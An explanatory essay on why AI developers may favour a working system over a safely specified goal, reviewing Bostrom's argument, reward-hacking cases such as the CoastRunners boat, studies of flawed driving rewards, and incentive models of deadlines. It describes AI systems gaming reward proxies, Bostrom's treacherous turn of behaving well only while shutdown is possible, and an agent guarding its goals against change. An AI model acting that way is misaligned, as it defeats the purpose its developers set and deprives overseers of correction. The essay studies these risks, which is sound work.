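# Why AI developers may put a working system ahead of a safely specified one

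## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Developers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system have to make it capable of a task, such as winning a game, answering questions or driving a car. They also have to specify what it should and should not do with that ability. Both jobs draw on the same people, money and time, and some writers on AI risk expect developers to skimp on the second. The best-known statement of this worry is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than humans. Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued that a programmer who wants an AI to work soon and to impress people would give it whatever goal is easiest to build. Such a goal might be pointless, and in a powerful system it might be dangerous.

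### The basic terms, with one example

Goal specification means stating what a system should and should not do, in a form that can steer it. That form may be program code, a numerical score, a set of examples or a written document. For example, the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner wants clean floors, no broken vases, a calm cat and no noise while the baby sleeps, and someone has to turn those wishes into a form the machine can use.

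A cheap sensor can weigh the dust that enters the bin, but a cat's calm is hard to measure. So the maker uses dust as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the maker wants, and trains the robot by reinforcement learning (RL). In this kind of training, a system tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts it towards the actions that score higher. The rule that gives the score is the reward function, and here it might be one point for each gram of dust. *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* quotes an explanation by the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, who gave the real example of the company DeepMind's Atari player, a program that learned video games by maximising a reward signal.

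After enough practice, a robot vacuum that earns points for collecting dust may learn to tip its bin onto the carpet and collect the same dust again for more points. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defines it in much the same way, as the use of loopholes or shortcuts that maximise reward and miss the goal. The robot is not faulty in the ordinary sense, since it does very well by the rule its developer wrote. Its behaviour fits what economists call Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* applies this law to reward. Among ordinary vacuum cleaners, a full bin goes with a clean floor, but that link can break when a learning machine is rewarded for a full bin.

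Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. The robot works but is badly aligned, and nobody would notice this at a trade fair, with one heap of dust on the floor and an audience watching.

### The passage in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom makes the claim on page 107, in the chapter on what a superintelligent machine would want. He first tells readers not to expect human motives in an AI, since its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi, or fill the future with paperclips. He then says it is easy to write a program that measures how many digits of pi a machine has calculated and stored, but nobody knows how to write one that reliably measures how far the world has achieved human flourishing or global justice.

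The comparison matters because, elsewhere in the book, Bostrom models an AI's goal as maximising expected utility. For each available action, the AI multiplies the probability of every possible outcome *w* by a number *U(w)* that stands for how good *w* is, and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the largest total. For the pi machine, *U(w)* is the count of digits. Everything else the developer cares about, including the people in the building, has zero weight in that sum unless somebody adds a term for it.

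Bostrom wrote that because a simple goal is easier for people to code and for an AI to learn, a programmer would install one if his focus were on "taking the quickest path to 'getting the AI to work'" and he cared little what the system did beyond looking intelligent. Bostrom did not say there how many programmers have that focus. He also combined two motives that can occur separately, finishing quickly and making the system look impressive. A team may face a deadline even if it has no public to impress, or may have plenty of time and spend it polishing a demonstration.

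Bostrom calls the system in question a seed AI, meaning a first system that can improve itself into a far more capable one. This makes a hasty choice riskier. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the source of much of the chapter, Bostrom argued that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, and so has a reason to prevent changes to them. He allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to win the trust of others. In general, though, a goal that a programmer meant as a placeholder could become hard to replace once the system was more capable than its makers.

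The sentence also gives a basis for predicting which goals real machines will have, which the chapter's main thesis does not. That thesis, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. It is a claim about what is possible, and a footnote in the 2012 paper says that the logical possibility of nearly every combination does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence some arbitrary or human-respecting goal. A prediction requires knowing something about the builders, and Bostrom suggests a hurried programmer. Because this suggestion is about people, it is a good deal easier to check than most of the book.

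### Earlier versions

The matching paragraph of the 2012 paper contains the sand, pi and paperclip examples, and the same judgement that simple goals are easier to build than a human-like set of values. The book adds the two measuring programs, and the programmer and his motive.

Bostrom had told the story differently before. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) quotes his 2003 essay, in which a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system and creates a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Nobody in that version is rushing or trying to impress anyone. The difference matters in practice because better methods and someone to check the work would help a team that errs while trying hard, but a team with other priorities may have both and not use them.

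The idea that good behaviour needs design work of its own is older still. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), developed it at book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Besides the field's usual aim of understanding and creating intelligence, he considered whether the resulting mind would do good or harm. He called the goal "Friendly AI", meaning that systems able to make plans in the real world would act to benefit humans and not harm them. He also discussed possible objections from sceptics, including a scenario in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, converts the solar system into computing equipment and wipes out humanity on the way. He replied hopefully that the scenario is shocking because everyone who hears it can tell at once that the act is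 unfriendly, and that if an AI could fully grasp whatever lets people tell this, its designers might need no compromises.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) asked the reader to imagine a genie that will enforce any moral principles it receives, exactly and everywhere. They called it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some tales does precisely what its master tells it. The genie fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat a single blissful moment if it is told to maximise pleasure, and painlessly kills everyone if it is told to minimise suffering. They attributed these results to the genie's great power and a literalness that leaves no room for common sense.

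They think people would give the genie bad instructions because human values are complex and partly hidden from the people who hold them. Part of their evidence is an experiment in which researchers asked men to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give some of them the face they had rejected. Very few noticed, and the rest explained why they had preferred it. The result is striking, but it is only indirect evidence about specifying a machine's goals. Haste plays no part in the paper's argument. The closest it comes is a footnote quoting the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1984 about programs that make themselves more powerful. Minsky thought that with such machines "the slightest accident of careless design" could put their goals ahead of ours.

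Muehlhauser and Helm also drew on a 2008 work by Yudkowsky to warn that a machine learning right and wrong from examples may pick up the wrong principle, because the cases used to train and check it happen to share some irrelevant feature. They illustrated this with a story, told by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus in 1992, about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well on the training pictures and then on pictures kept out of the training, which impressed the army even more. It failed on fresh photographs. Somebody then noticed that the pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. The story isn't tied to a named study and is best read as a parable. It fits Bostrom's programmer fairly well, since the system worked, the demonstration impressed its audience, and the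 first check could not have revealed the fault.

*The unfinished fable of the sparrows*, which opens Bostrom (2014), is about a flock that wants an owl to help with the nests and watch for the cat. Taming an owl looks too difficult to start with, so the flock flies off to find an egg first. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on the taming. They find it as hard as the others had said, with no owl to practise on, and dread the flock's return.

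The flock in the fable puts off the taming, and no sparrow does so to show off. Its reason has some merit, because the sparrows who stay behind are hampered by having no owl to practise on. Postponement is a milder charge than the one on page 107, where the programmer scarcely cares what the system will do, and it is easier to believe of people who talk about safety a great deal.

### Four steps

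Bostrom's sentence supports a conclusion about danger only together with other premises. Set out in order, the argument has four steps:

1. A goal that makes a system work costs less to specify than a safe one.
2. Developers who face deadlines, or who have an audience to impress, choose the cheaper goal.
3. Nobody catches or repairs the fault in time.
4. The fault does serious harm once the system is capable enough.

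Each can fail while the others hold. The makers of the vacuum cleaner might choose the dust score and then get a thousand machines back from angry customers, in which case the cheap goal was a false economy and the next model will have a better one. Even moderate doubt about each step adds up. If every step had a probability of 70%, given the steps before it, all four would hold together about 24% of the time. (The figures are only an illustration.)

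Bostrom argues that a safe goal is harder to specify by contrasting calculating digits of pi with promoting human flourishing. The contrast is persuasive, but these are two extremes, and most commercial systems have goals somewhere in between. His claim about which goal developers would choose is conditional, and he gives no data for it.

Bostrom also argues that the fault may be hard to catch, an argument the philosopher John Danaher summarised in a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Suppose a system's goal is to make people smile. It could achieve this by paralysing their faces. If the programmers foresee this and forbid direct interference with the facial muscles, the system could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Each patch blocks only the route that somebody thought of. Bostrom thinks testing may not help either, because a sufficiently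 clever system could behave as its makers wish for as long as they can shut it down. He calls this the treacherous turn. Danaher warned that the assumptions behind it have significant epistemic costs. One is that passing a test is only weak evidence of safety if a dangerous system would pass it too.

The claim that serious harm could follow depends on Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same means, including their own survival and more resources. The pi machine, for example, can calculate more digits with more computers, so it has a use for any material that can be made into computers. Bostrom adds that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Without these premises, the argument supports a weaker conclusion, that products may work in demonstrations but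 misbehave in people's homes.

Neglect can also occur in writing the goal, testing the system or containing it during the test. These are separate duties, often with different people in charge, so a lapse in one is poor evidence of a lapse in another. A team may write a careful goal, for example, and then test the system on a network that gives it access to the outside world. The sentence on page 107 is about writing the goal.

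### What has changed since 2014

Bostrom's programmer mostly writes the goal by hand. In the passage on expected utility, Bostrom describes a programmer who wants a seed AI to promote happiness and so needs a function that scores possible worlds by how much happiness they contain. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so the programmer must define it from scratch. Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that a goal system must be explicit to be safe.

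Developers have since taken the other approach. They train a large neural network on an enormous amount of text, then adjust its behaviour using examples of good answers, ratings from people or other models, and programs that check whether work is correct. Some also write a document of principles and train the model to follow it. No line of code in the resulting system defines its goal. Bostrom's book does have sections on reinforcement learning and on letting a machine learn values, but the change alters what his claim means in practice.

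Part of the problem has become less pressing. A developer can now describe a humane goal in plain English with almost no effort, and a language model has learned from its training text roughly what people mean by happiness, well enough to distinguish it from a paralysed smile. This goes some way towards the machine Yudkowsky hoped for in 2001.

But a system can represent what its makers meant without being guided by it. Bostrom made this point about his imagined machine, which may well understand that the programmers wanted something else and still pursue the goal they installed. In reinforcement learning, the score shapes the system's behavior, and some scores are much easier to produce than others. Recording whether a program passes its tests or a user clicks the thumbs-up takes a moment, but an expert may need days to judge whether the program is safe to run for five years or whether the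 advice was good for the user, if anyone can judge it at all. A developer in a hurry can therefore make the choice Bostrom described without writing any goal, by training on whichever score was quickest to build.

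## Why is a safe goal harder to specify than one that makes a system work?

A programmer can grade a machine that calculates pi by computing the digits with a second method and counting the matches up to the first error, but there is no such test for happiness. Bostrom added that defining happiness through other human concepts, such as enjoyment, would not be enough, because each of those also needs a definition, and the definitions must eventually be written in terms of mathematical operators and memory addresses.

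For most commercial systems, part of the job is easy to measure, and the rest is a long list of things the system should avoid while doing it.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building. A scanner at every desk reads the parcels' barcodes, so the developer can write the first line of the reward function in a minute: 10 points for each parcel that arrives. After training on that line, the robot takes a shortcut through the café and makes 240 deliveries a day, compared with the 200 it could make by taking a longer route through an empty corridor. The shortcut earns an extra 400 points a day, and anyone watching can see how fast the robot is.

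About once in 1,000 trips through the café, the robot knocks a cup off a table and breaks it. It breaks nothing in the corridor. The developer adds a penalty of 100 points per broken cup, which cancels the reward for ten deliveries. At 240 trips a day, the robot breaks a cup about every four days, so the penalty averages 24 points a day. The café route still scores 376 points a day more than the corridor, and more training would not change the robot's route. The penalty has to exceed about 1,670 points (the original 400-point lead divided by 0.24 cups a day) before the corridor scores higher. To work this out, the developer needs to know the breakage rate on both routes. The robot also needs a camera, and software that can tell a broken cup from one that somebody has put on the floor.

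A penalty for running into people takes even more work to specify. Suppose the robot hits someone in the café once in 50,000 trips, or about every seven months. A week's trial has 1,680 trips and only a 3% chance of including a collision. In the other 97% of trials, nobody would see the benefit of a good collision penalty, but they would see the robot deliver 40 fewer parcels a day because it kept to the corridor. To be 95% confident that collisions are rarer than one in 50,000 trips, a tester would need about 150,000 trips without one, which would take the robot more than 20 months.

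These rates are made up, but developers do have trouble guessing where the rare case will be. In driving simulations for *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), an autonomous car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles on it, which a simple ranking by difficulty would count as easy. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues suggested how this happens in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). A designer makes sure the reward works in the situations they picture, but the machine later meets one they didn't, such as a new type of terrain. The researchers proposed having the machine treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, and plan cautiously in situations that evidence doesn't cover.

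### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a well-known example of a developer relying on a goal that was easy to specify. OpenAI was training agents on video games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Human players understand that the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark.

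An agent playing a boat-racing game found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players. Clark and Amodei wrote that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what developers want, so they end up using "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

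DeepMind (2020) described the targets as an example of reward shaping, which means giving points on the way to a goal because a learner may take far too long to reach the goal by chance. Shaping often speeds up training, but it can change which behaviour earns the most points. A boat can finish a race only once, but it can keep earning points from reappearing targets for as long as the race goes on.

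Somebody could have specified a better goal for the boat. A bonus for finishing is not hard to write, and Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. They don't mention a deadline, though. They describe an assumption that nobody had checked. The fault was also very easy to notice, and they would probably never have found it if the boat had misbehaved only once in 50,000 races.

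### Why contracts have gaps

Employers have a similar problem with people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared reward functions with contracts. A complete contract would state what each side must do and what it would receive in every possible situation, but hardly any contract does. In their example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete but doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

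Some gaps exist because the people drafting the contract cannot think of everything. The parties leave others deliberately, because another clause would take more effort than they want to make. Still others remain because no court could enforce the missing clause, since nobody can observe the event or describe it clearly enough. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found a counterpart to each in reward design. A designer may not foresee the café, may foresee it and decide against the extra work, or may want something that no known technique can teach a machine.

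This helps separate neglect from difficulty. A developer who decides against the extra work is guilty of neglect, as Bostrom accused his programmer of being. The problem is difficulty when no known technique can teach a system what the developer wants, and a longer schedule would not help unless somebody also solved the research problem. A failure of foresight could be either, since another week's thought would reveal some oversights but not others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leaned towards difficulty, calling misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", but they were arguing from an analogy and had no data on how often each cause occurs.

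The comparison also explains why a human courier would not need a penalty for cups. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discussed a robot that earns rewards for moving boxes across a room and ignores a vase that appears in its path. A person with the same terms would walk around the vase. Her written contract leaves out vases, but she knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. Law and custom fill the gaps in her contract, and the robot has only the reward function. (A language model has at least read about law and custom, which the robots of 2018 had not.)

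Economists have also found that paying people for easily measured work can harm work that is harder to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cited Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 work on teachers. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, they have a reason to spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. The delivery robot's first line can cause similar harm if the developer doubles the reward per parcel to get a quicker robot. Entering the café then becomes worth 800 extra points a day, and the 2,000-point breakage penalty that used to keep the robot out is no longer enough.

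### Published rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for such faults in real reward functions. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected driving venues. They arbitrarily chose ten for close study. Only one of the ten described its reward and the related settings thoroughly, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

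One test by Knox and colleagues compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. They could calculate the totals for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashed the higher total. This can happen when the points for progress before the crash outweigh the penalty for crashing.

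Another test is to calculate how often a car may crash before it would score better by staying parked. In an example with round numbers from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a safe trip earns 10 points, a parked car earns 0 and a crash loses 50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so this reward favors driving over staying parked. Driving and staying parked score equally when there are five safe trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km.

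Knox and colleagues calculated the break-even distance for the nine published rewards and compared it with the crash records of American drivers. Even the strictest reward allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, based on their rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and the researchers accepted that road-safety standards should not apply to it.

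One argument for mild penalties is that a car crashes constantly at the start of training, and if every crash is heavily penalized, it may learn only to stand still. Knox and colleagues answered that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. But this takes extra work, and a mild penalty gets the car moving without that work. The same choice therefore makes the system work and makes the goal wrong, which is close to what Bostrom described.

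Shaping was also common. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded a driving habit, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes, in addition to or instead of a result. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving oddly. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until they were satisfied with how the car drove.

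Knox and colleagues saw no spectacular loopholes like the circling boat, perhaps because trial and error removes them. But trial and error only removes faults that someone notices, and a crash penalty that is far too small may go unnoticed if the car happens to drive well in the simulator.

The comparison with the parked car is the study's most telling evidence about neglect. It needs only addition, so ignorance of human values cannot explain why seven rewards failed it. The comparison doesn't show why nobody did the sum. The researchers may have been busy, may not have thought of it, or may have meant the reward only as a training aid, not as a description of good driving. These were also research papers, and the software in cars on the road may be better. Knox and colleagues made clear that they did not want to condemn the work. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement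 Learning* (2024) said that the field still put too little emphasis on designing rewards for driving.

### Thirty people and a small grid

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how people write reward functions. They first surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their latest reward function. For the main study, they recruited 30 people at four American research universities: 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. The paper's term for them, "experts", slightly overstates their experience. Each had one hour and received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

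The task was a simple game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it can eat only when not thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

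Participants could have specified the task correctly by giving the agent one point whenever it was not hungry and nothing otherwise. This reward copies the true score, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. Almost all participants (97%) shaped the reward anyway, and 53% of them submitted one that failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as failing if an agent following it perfectly would do worse than it should in at least one layout of the grid. The share of correct rewards was 83% when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

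One participant reasoned that the best state was to be neither hungry nor thirsty, and gave it 1 point. Being both hungry and thirsty was worst and got −1, being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. An agent does best under this sensible-sounding ranking by standing at the water and drinking forever, which earns 0.3 points a step, or up to 60 points over the game. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps away, and an agent that sets out for it has about a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way. It then loses a point a step until it gets back to the water.

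Most participants (83%) ranked the states this way. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, even though the algorithm works with accumulated reward. Booth and colleagues considered this the main cause of the faulty rewards.

Testing did not reliably expose the mistake. Each training run placed food and water in two random corners of a grid of 16 or 36 squares, and the two are in opposite corners in four of the 12 possible layouts. Someone who tested a final reward only once therefore had a two-in-three chance of missing this harder case. This is the same problem as in the delivery robot example.

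Trial and error also tied rewards to one set-up. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easy layouts, 15 had tried but not submitted another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. The correlation between the rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. A developer who tunes a reward until it works with one group of settings therefore learns little about whether it will work with others.

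The study fits poorly with Bostrom's explanation, though it doesn't undermine the claim that safe goals are hard to specify. The participants knew the true goal, had a small sum of money at stake and had no audience to impress, yet about half still got it wrong. People seem able to make this mistake even when they care about the result. Lack of time may have contributed, but the study can't measure its effect because every session lasted an hour. The study also covers only one game, with a goal that fits in a line of code. Booth and colleagues noted that in many real tasks, stating the true goal is itself hard.

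### Would more time have helped?

Knox and colleagues had trouble defining a few parts of a good driving reward. They considered measuring progress towards the destination by the share of the route covered, but then a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. They would rather use the second for their own commute. Obeying the law was harder to measure, because the penalties include fines, lost time and occasionally prison, and there is no agreed way to add them up. They were confident that passenger comfort mattered but could not say exactly what to measure.

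Some parts of a safe goal are easier to specify than they look. American government agencies already put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death, and in 2020 the Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. A designer could use that figure to weigh the risk of fatal crashes against fuel and time. Some of the things nobody has specified yet could therefore probably be specified.

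Muslimani and colleagues tested a tool that might help with the second list. A person ranks a few sample runs from best to worst, and the tool compares this ranking with the one that the reward function implies. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, a person would rank a safe trip first, a parked car second and a crash last. A reward function that still ranks the safe trip first but puts the crash above the parked car agrees on two pairs and disagrees on one, so it scores 1/3 out of a maximum of 1.

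Eleven practitioners chose among reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty game. With the tool, they picked a reward that produced a good agent 41% more often, and they found the work less demanding. So some bad choices came from the lack of an easy way to check rewards, rather than from indifference or an impossible problem. However, eleven people is a small sample, and choosing a reward is easier than writing one. The study also isn't an independent replication, since Booth and Knox helped write it.

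More recent methods automate most of the labour of designing rewards. In those that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares, a language model writes a batch of reward functions, a computer trains a simulated robot on each, and the model revises the best one based on the results. These rewards typically score far higher than human-written ones on benchmarks. If tedium were the main reason for bad rewards, they should be becoming less common.

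The difficulty of specifying what people want from a system persists in some tasks. In one study, two of the researchers watched videos of trained robots and rated whether each had done the task, and whether it had done so in the way they expected. On simple jobs for a robot arm, such as pressing a button, their ratings of success correlated closely with the benchmark score (0.78), but the correlation fell to 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. Of 67 policies that the humanoid robots had learned for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and both raters found all nine unnatural. To check that the fault lay in the scoring, the researchers scripted one robot by hand to hop along facing backwards and another to rock on the spot, and both scored about as well.

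A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch did well on a benchmark's main score even though it pressed on the simulated arm at one point with a force of over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. It did badly on a second score, designed to reflect what patients would like. The benchmark therefore had a way to penalise the behaviour, but the main score left it out. The two raters agreed less about whether a robot had moved naturally (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether it had succeeded (0.83). With only two raters, both of them authors, these numbers are tentative, but they fit the contrast between pi and happiness, since people can more easily agree that a job is finished than that the robot did it properly.

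None of these studies can show how much of the problem is due to neglect. That would require giving similar developers the same task and varying the time they had or the reward for finishing quickly. Knox and colleagues come closest to separating neglect from difficulty, because they found faults that a few minutes of arithmetic would have exposed and also encountered goals that they could not define themselves. But researchers who cared a good deal about safety may still have missed a fault that was easy to find.

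## Why would developers who care about safety still neglect it?

A developer can know about a fault, want to fix it and still leave it in, because a manager is watching how long the work takes. *Will tighter deadlines improve software quality*, a column on StickyMinds, a site for software testers, quotes a programmer in this position. At the programmer's company, people tested in their spare time, and managers called them unproductive if they tested too much. "No one ever, ever got a bad review for shoving out sloppy, unmaintainable software," the programmer wrote. This is one person's complaint, but the programmer clearly cared about the software, unlike the one in Bostrom's account, who hardly minds what the system does.

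### Two tasks, one of them measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants several things from a worker and can measure only some of them. For an AI developer, one task might be visible function, such as new features and good benchmark scores, and the other might be safety, which is hard to measure before release. The worker spends *f* hours on function and *s* hours on safety. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of *α* for each hour's worth of function, and the worker chooses *f* and *s* to maximise

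*αf* − *C(f, s)*.

*C* is the personal burden of the work, such as tiredness and lost evenings, minus any satisfaction the worker gets from it. The fixed wage doesn't affect the choice, because the worker receives it either way. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people enjoy working up to some limit, whereas many economic models assume that nobody works without a bonus. A worker in their model can therefore care about safety.

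Suppose a developer is content to work 30 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour costs her more than the last: about $10 by the 40th hour and $20 by the 50th. She also cares about safety, and values another hour on it at $200 divided by the hours she has already given it. The value is $20 after ten hours and $10 after 20. (In symbols, *C* = ½(*f* + *s* − 30)² − 200 ln *s*.)

For example, a developer who earns a $10 bonus for each hour she spends on function might work 40 hours a week, stopping when $10 is no longer enough to make her work another hour. She spends 20 hours on safety and 20 on function, because after 20 hours on safety, another is worth less to her than the bonus. If her employer doubles the bonus to $20, she works 50 hours a week, with 40 on function and ten on safety. She cares about safety as much as before, but each hour she spends on it now costs her $20 in lost bonus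 instead of $10.

The employer sees the output of function double but cannot see that work on safety has halved. If an hour on function is worth $30 to the employer and an hour on safety is worth $90, the value of the employee's week has fallen from $2,400 to $2,100, while her bonus has risen from $200 to $800.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derived the bonus that an employer should set in this situation:

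*α* = (*B*<sub>f</sub> − *B*<sub>s</sub> × *C*<sub>fs</sub>/*C*<sub>ss</sub>) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*<sub>ff</sub> − *C*<sub>fs</sub>²/*C*<sub>ss</sub>)).

*B*<sub>f</sub> and *B*<sub>s</sub> are the values to the employer of another hour on function and on safety. The subscripts on *C* mark its second derivatives, and the ratio *C*<sub>fs</sub>/*C*<sub>ss</sub> is the number of safety hours that each extra hour on function displaces. The denominator lowers the bonus if the measure is noisy (*σ*²) and the worker dislikes uncertain pay (*r*). In the example, 20 more hours on function displaced ten on safety, or half an hour for each extra hour. The numerator therefore averages 30 − 90 × ½ = −$15, which means that an employer with those values should not have raised the bonus.

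The effect is stronger if the worker finds the two tasks equally enjoyable and equally tiring per hour. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then leads the worker to spend no time on the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this case to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and can be very disruptive. Homeowners also want courtesy, good advice and attention to detail, which they can't measure. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, and their building contracts often do reward punctuality. If a job is worthless without its unmeasured part, the best contract pays a fixed wage. The contractor will still work for as long as he enjoys it, and will be happy to divide that time as the owner asks.

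Restaurant chains provide some real-world support for the model. At chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, the owner of a franchised restaurant kept at least 90% of its sales revenue, while the manager of an almost identical company-owned restaurant typically got no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the franchise owner also profits from the restaurant's future value and so has a reason to look after it, whereas a manager on a large sales bonus might let it run down. This evidence doesn't show how AI companies reward their staff. The model applies to them only to the extent that they pay or promote people for visible results, as some of their staff have described.

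Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. An AI company could follow this advice by hiring a separate safety team on fixed salaries, so that no bonus would tempt the team to neglect safety. But if the team asked for another month of testing, a manager would still have to choose between that request and the release date, and the manager's bonus may depend on releasing on time.

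The model also assumes that the employer wants the unmeasured task done. If most of the harm from an unsafe system would fall on strangers, *B*<sub>s</sub> is smaller for the company than for society. A company following the formula would then set too strong a bonus for function.

### Deadlines and shortcuts

Robert Austin of Harvard Business School described a case in which developers were installing software in a new factory and knew that a failure would be expensive. They fell behind and took a shortcut that they expected to crash the system later, when their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed as expected a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have, according to *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release from the operations research society INFORMS.

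*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) models developers who care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will damage their careers. Two developers report to a manager who cannot detect shortcuts. Each has a probability *p* of getting an impossible deadline, and neither knows what the other got. A developer whose deadline is possible does good work on time, but one whose deadline is impossible must either report a delay or take a shortcut.

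Either choice can hurt a developer. A developer who is late while the colleague appears to be on time suffers a career penalty, *C* (a single number, unrelated to the cost function above). If one of them takes a shortcut, both suffer a smaller penalty, *Q*₁, because poor software harms the company's reputation. If both take shortcuts, each suffers *Q*₂, which is larger than *Q*₁ but smaller than *C*.

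*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) used a loss of *C* = 4 points for a delay when a colleague is on time, and *Q*₁ = 2 points for a shortcut. Suppose a developer has an impossible deadline and a colleague who never takes shortcuts. If a share *p* of deadlines are impossible, the colleague is on time with probability 1 − *p*. When *p* is 20%, the developer's expected loss from reporting a delay is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points, so she takes the shortcut. When *p* is 80%, it is only 0.8 points, so she reports the delay. The two options have the same expected loss when *p* = 1 − *Q*₁/*C*, or 50%.

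Managers often try to protect quality by adding slack to the schedule. In Austin's model, slack makes impossible deadlines rarer, but a developer who still gets one takes shortcuts to avoid the stigma of being late when nearly everyone else is on time. Austin concluded that managers could eliminate shortcuts by setting deadlines so tight that people often miss them, because being late would then carry little stigma. He advised managers to use generous estimates for planning and give developers tighter target dates.

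This works only if developers expect honesty from each other. A colleague who always takes shortcuts always appears to be on time, so a developer who reports a delay always looks bad. With 80% of deadlines impossible, she would lose 4 points for reporting the delay plus 1.6 for the colleague's expected shortcuts, 5.6 in total, compared with 2.8 if she took a shortcut herself. A team that habitually takes shortcuts would therefore have no reason to stop.

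Basten and colleagues ran the first tests of the model, with German students finishing a course in software development. In one experiment, 48 students played it as an abstract game for money. Austin's theory predicts that nobody will report a delay when fewer than half of deadlines are impossible, and everybody will when more than half are. Students with an impossible deadline reported the delay 25% of the time when 40% of deadlines were impossible, 58% when 60% were, 56% when 75% were and 79% when 90% were. In a second experiment, 124 students wrote small pieces of web-page code. The share of honest reports rose from 43% when 40% of deadlines were impossible to 60% when 90% were, but a test comparing pairs of students found no significant trend.

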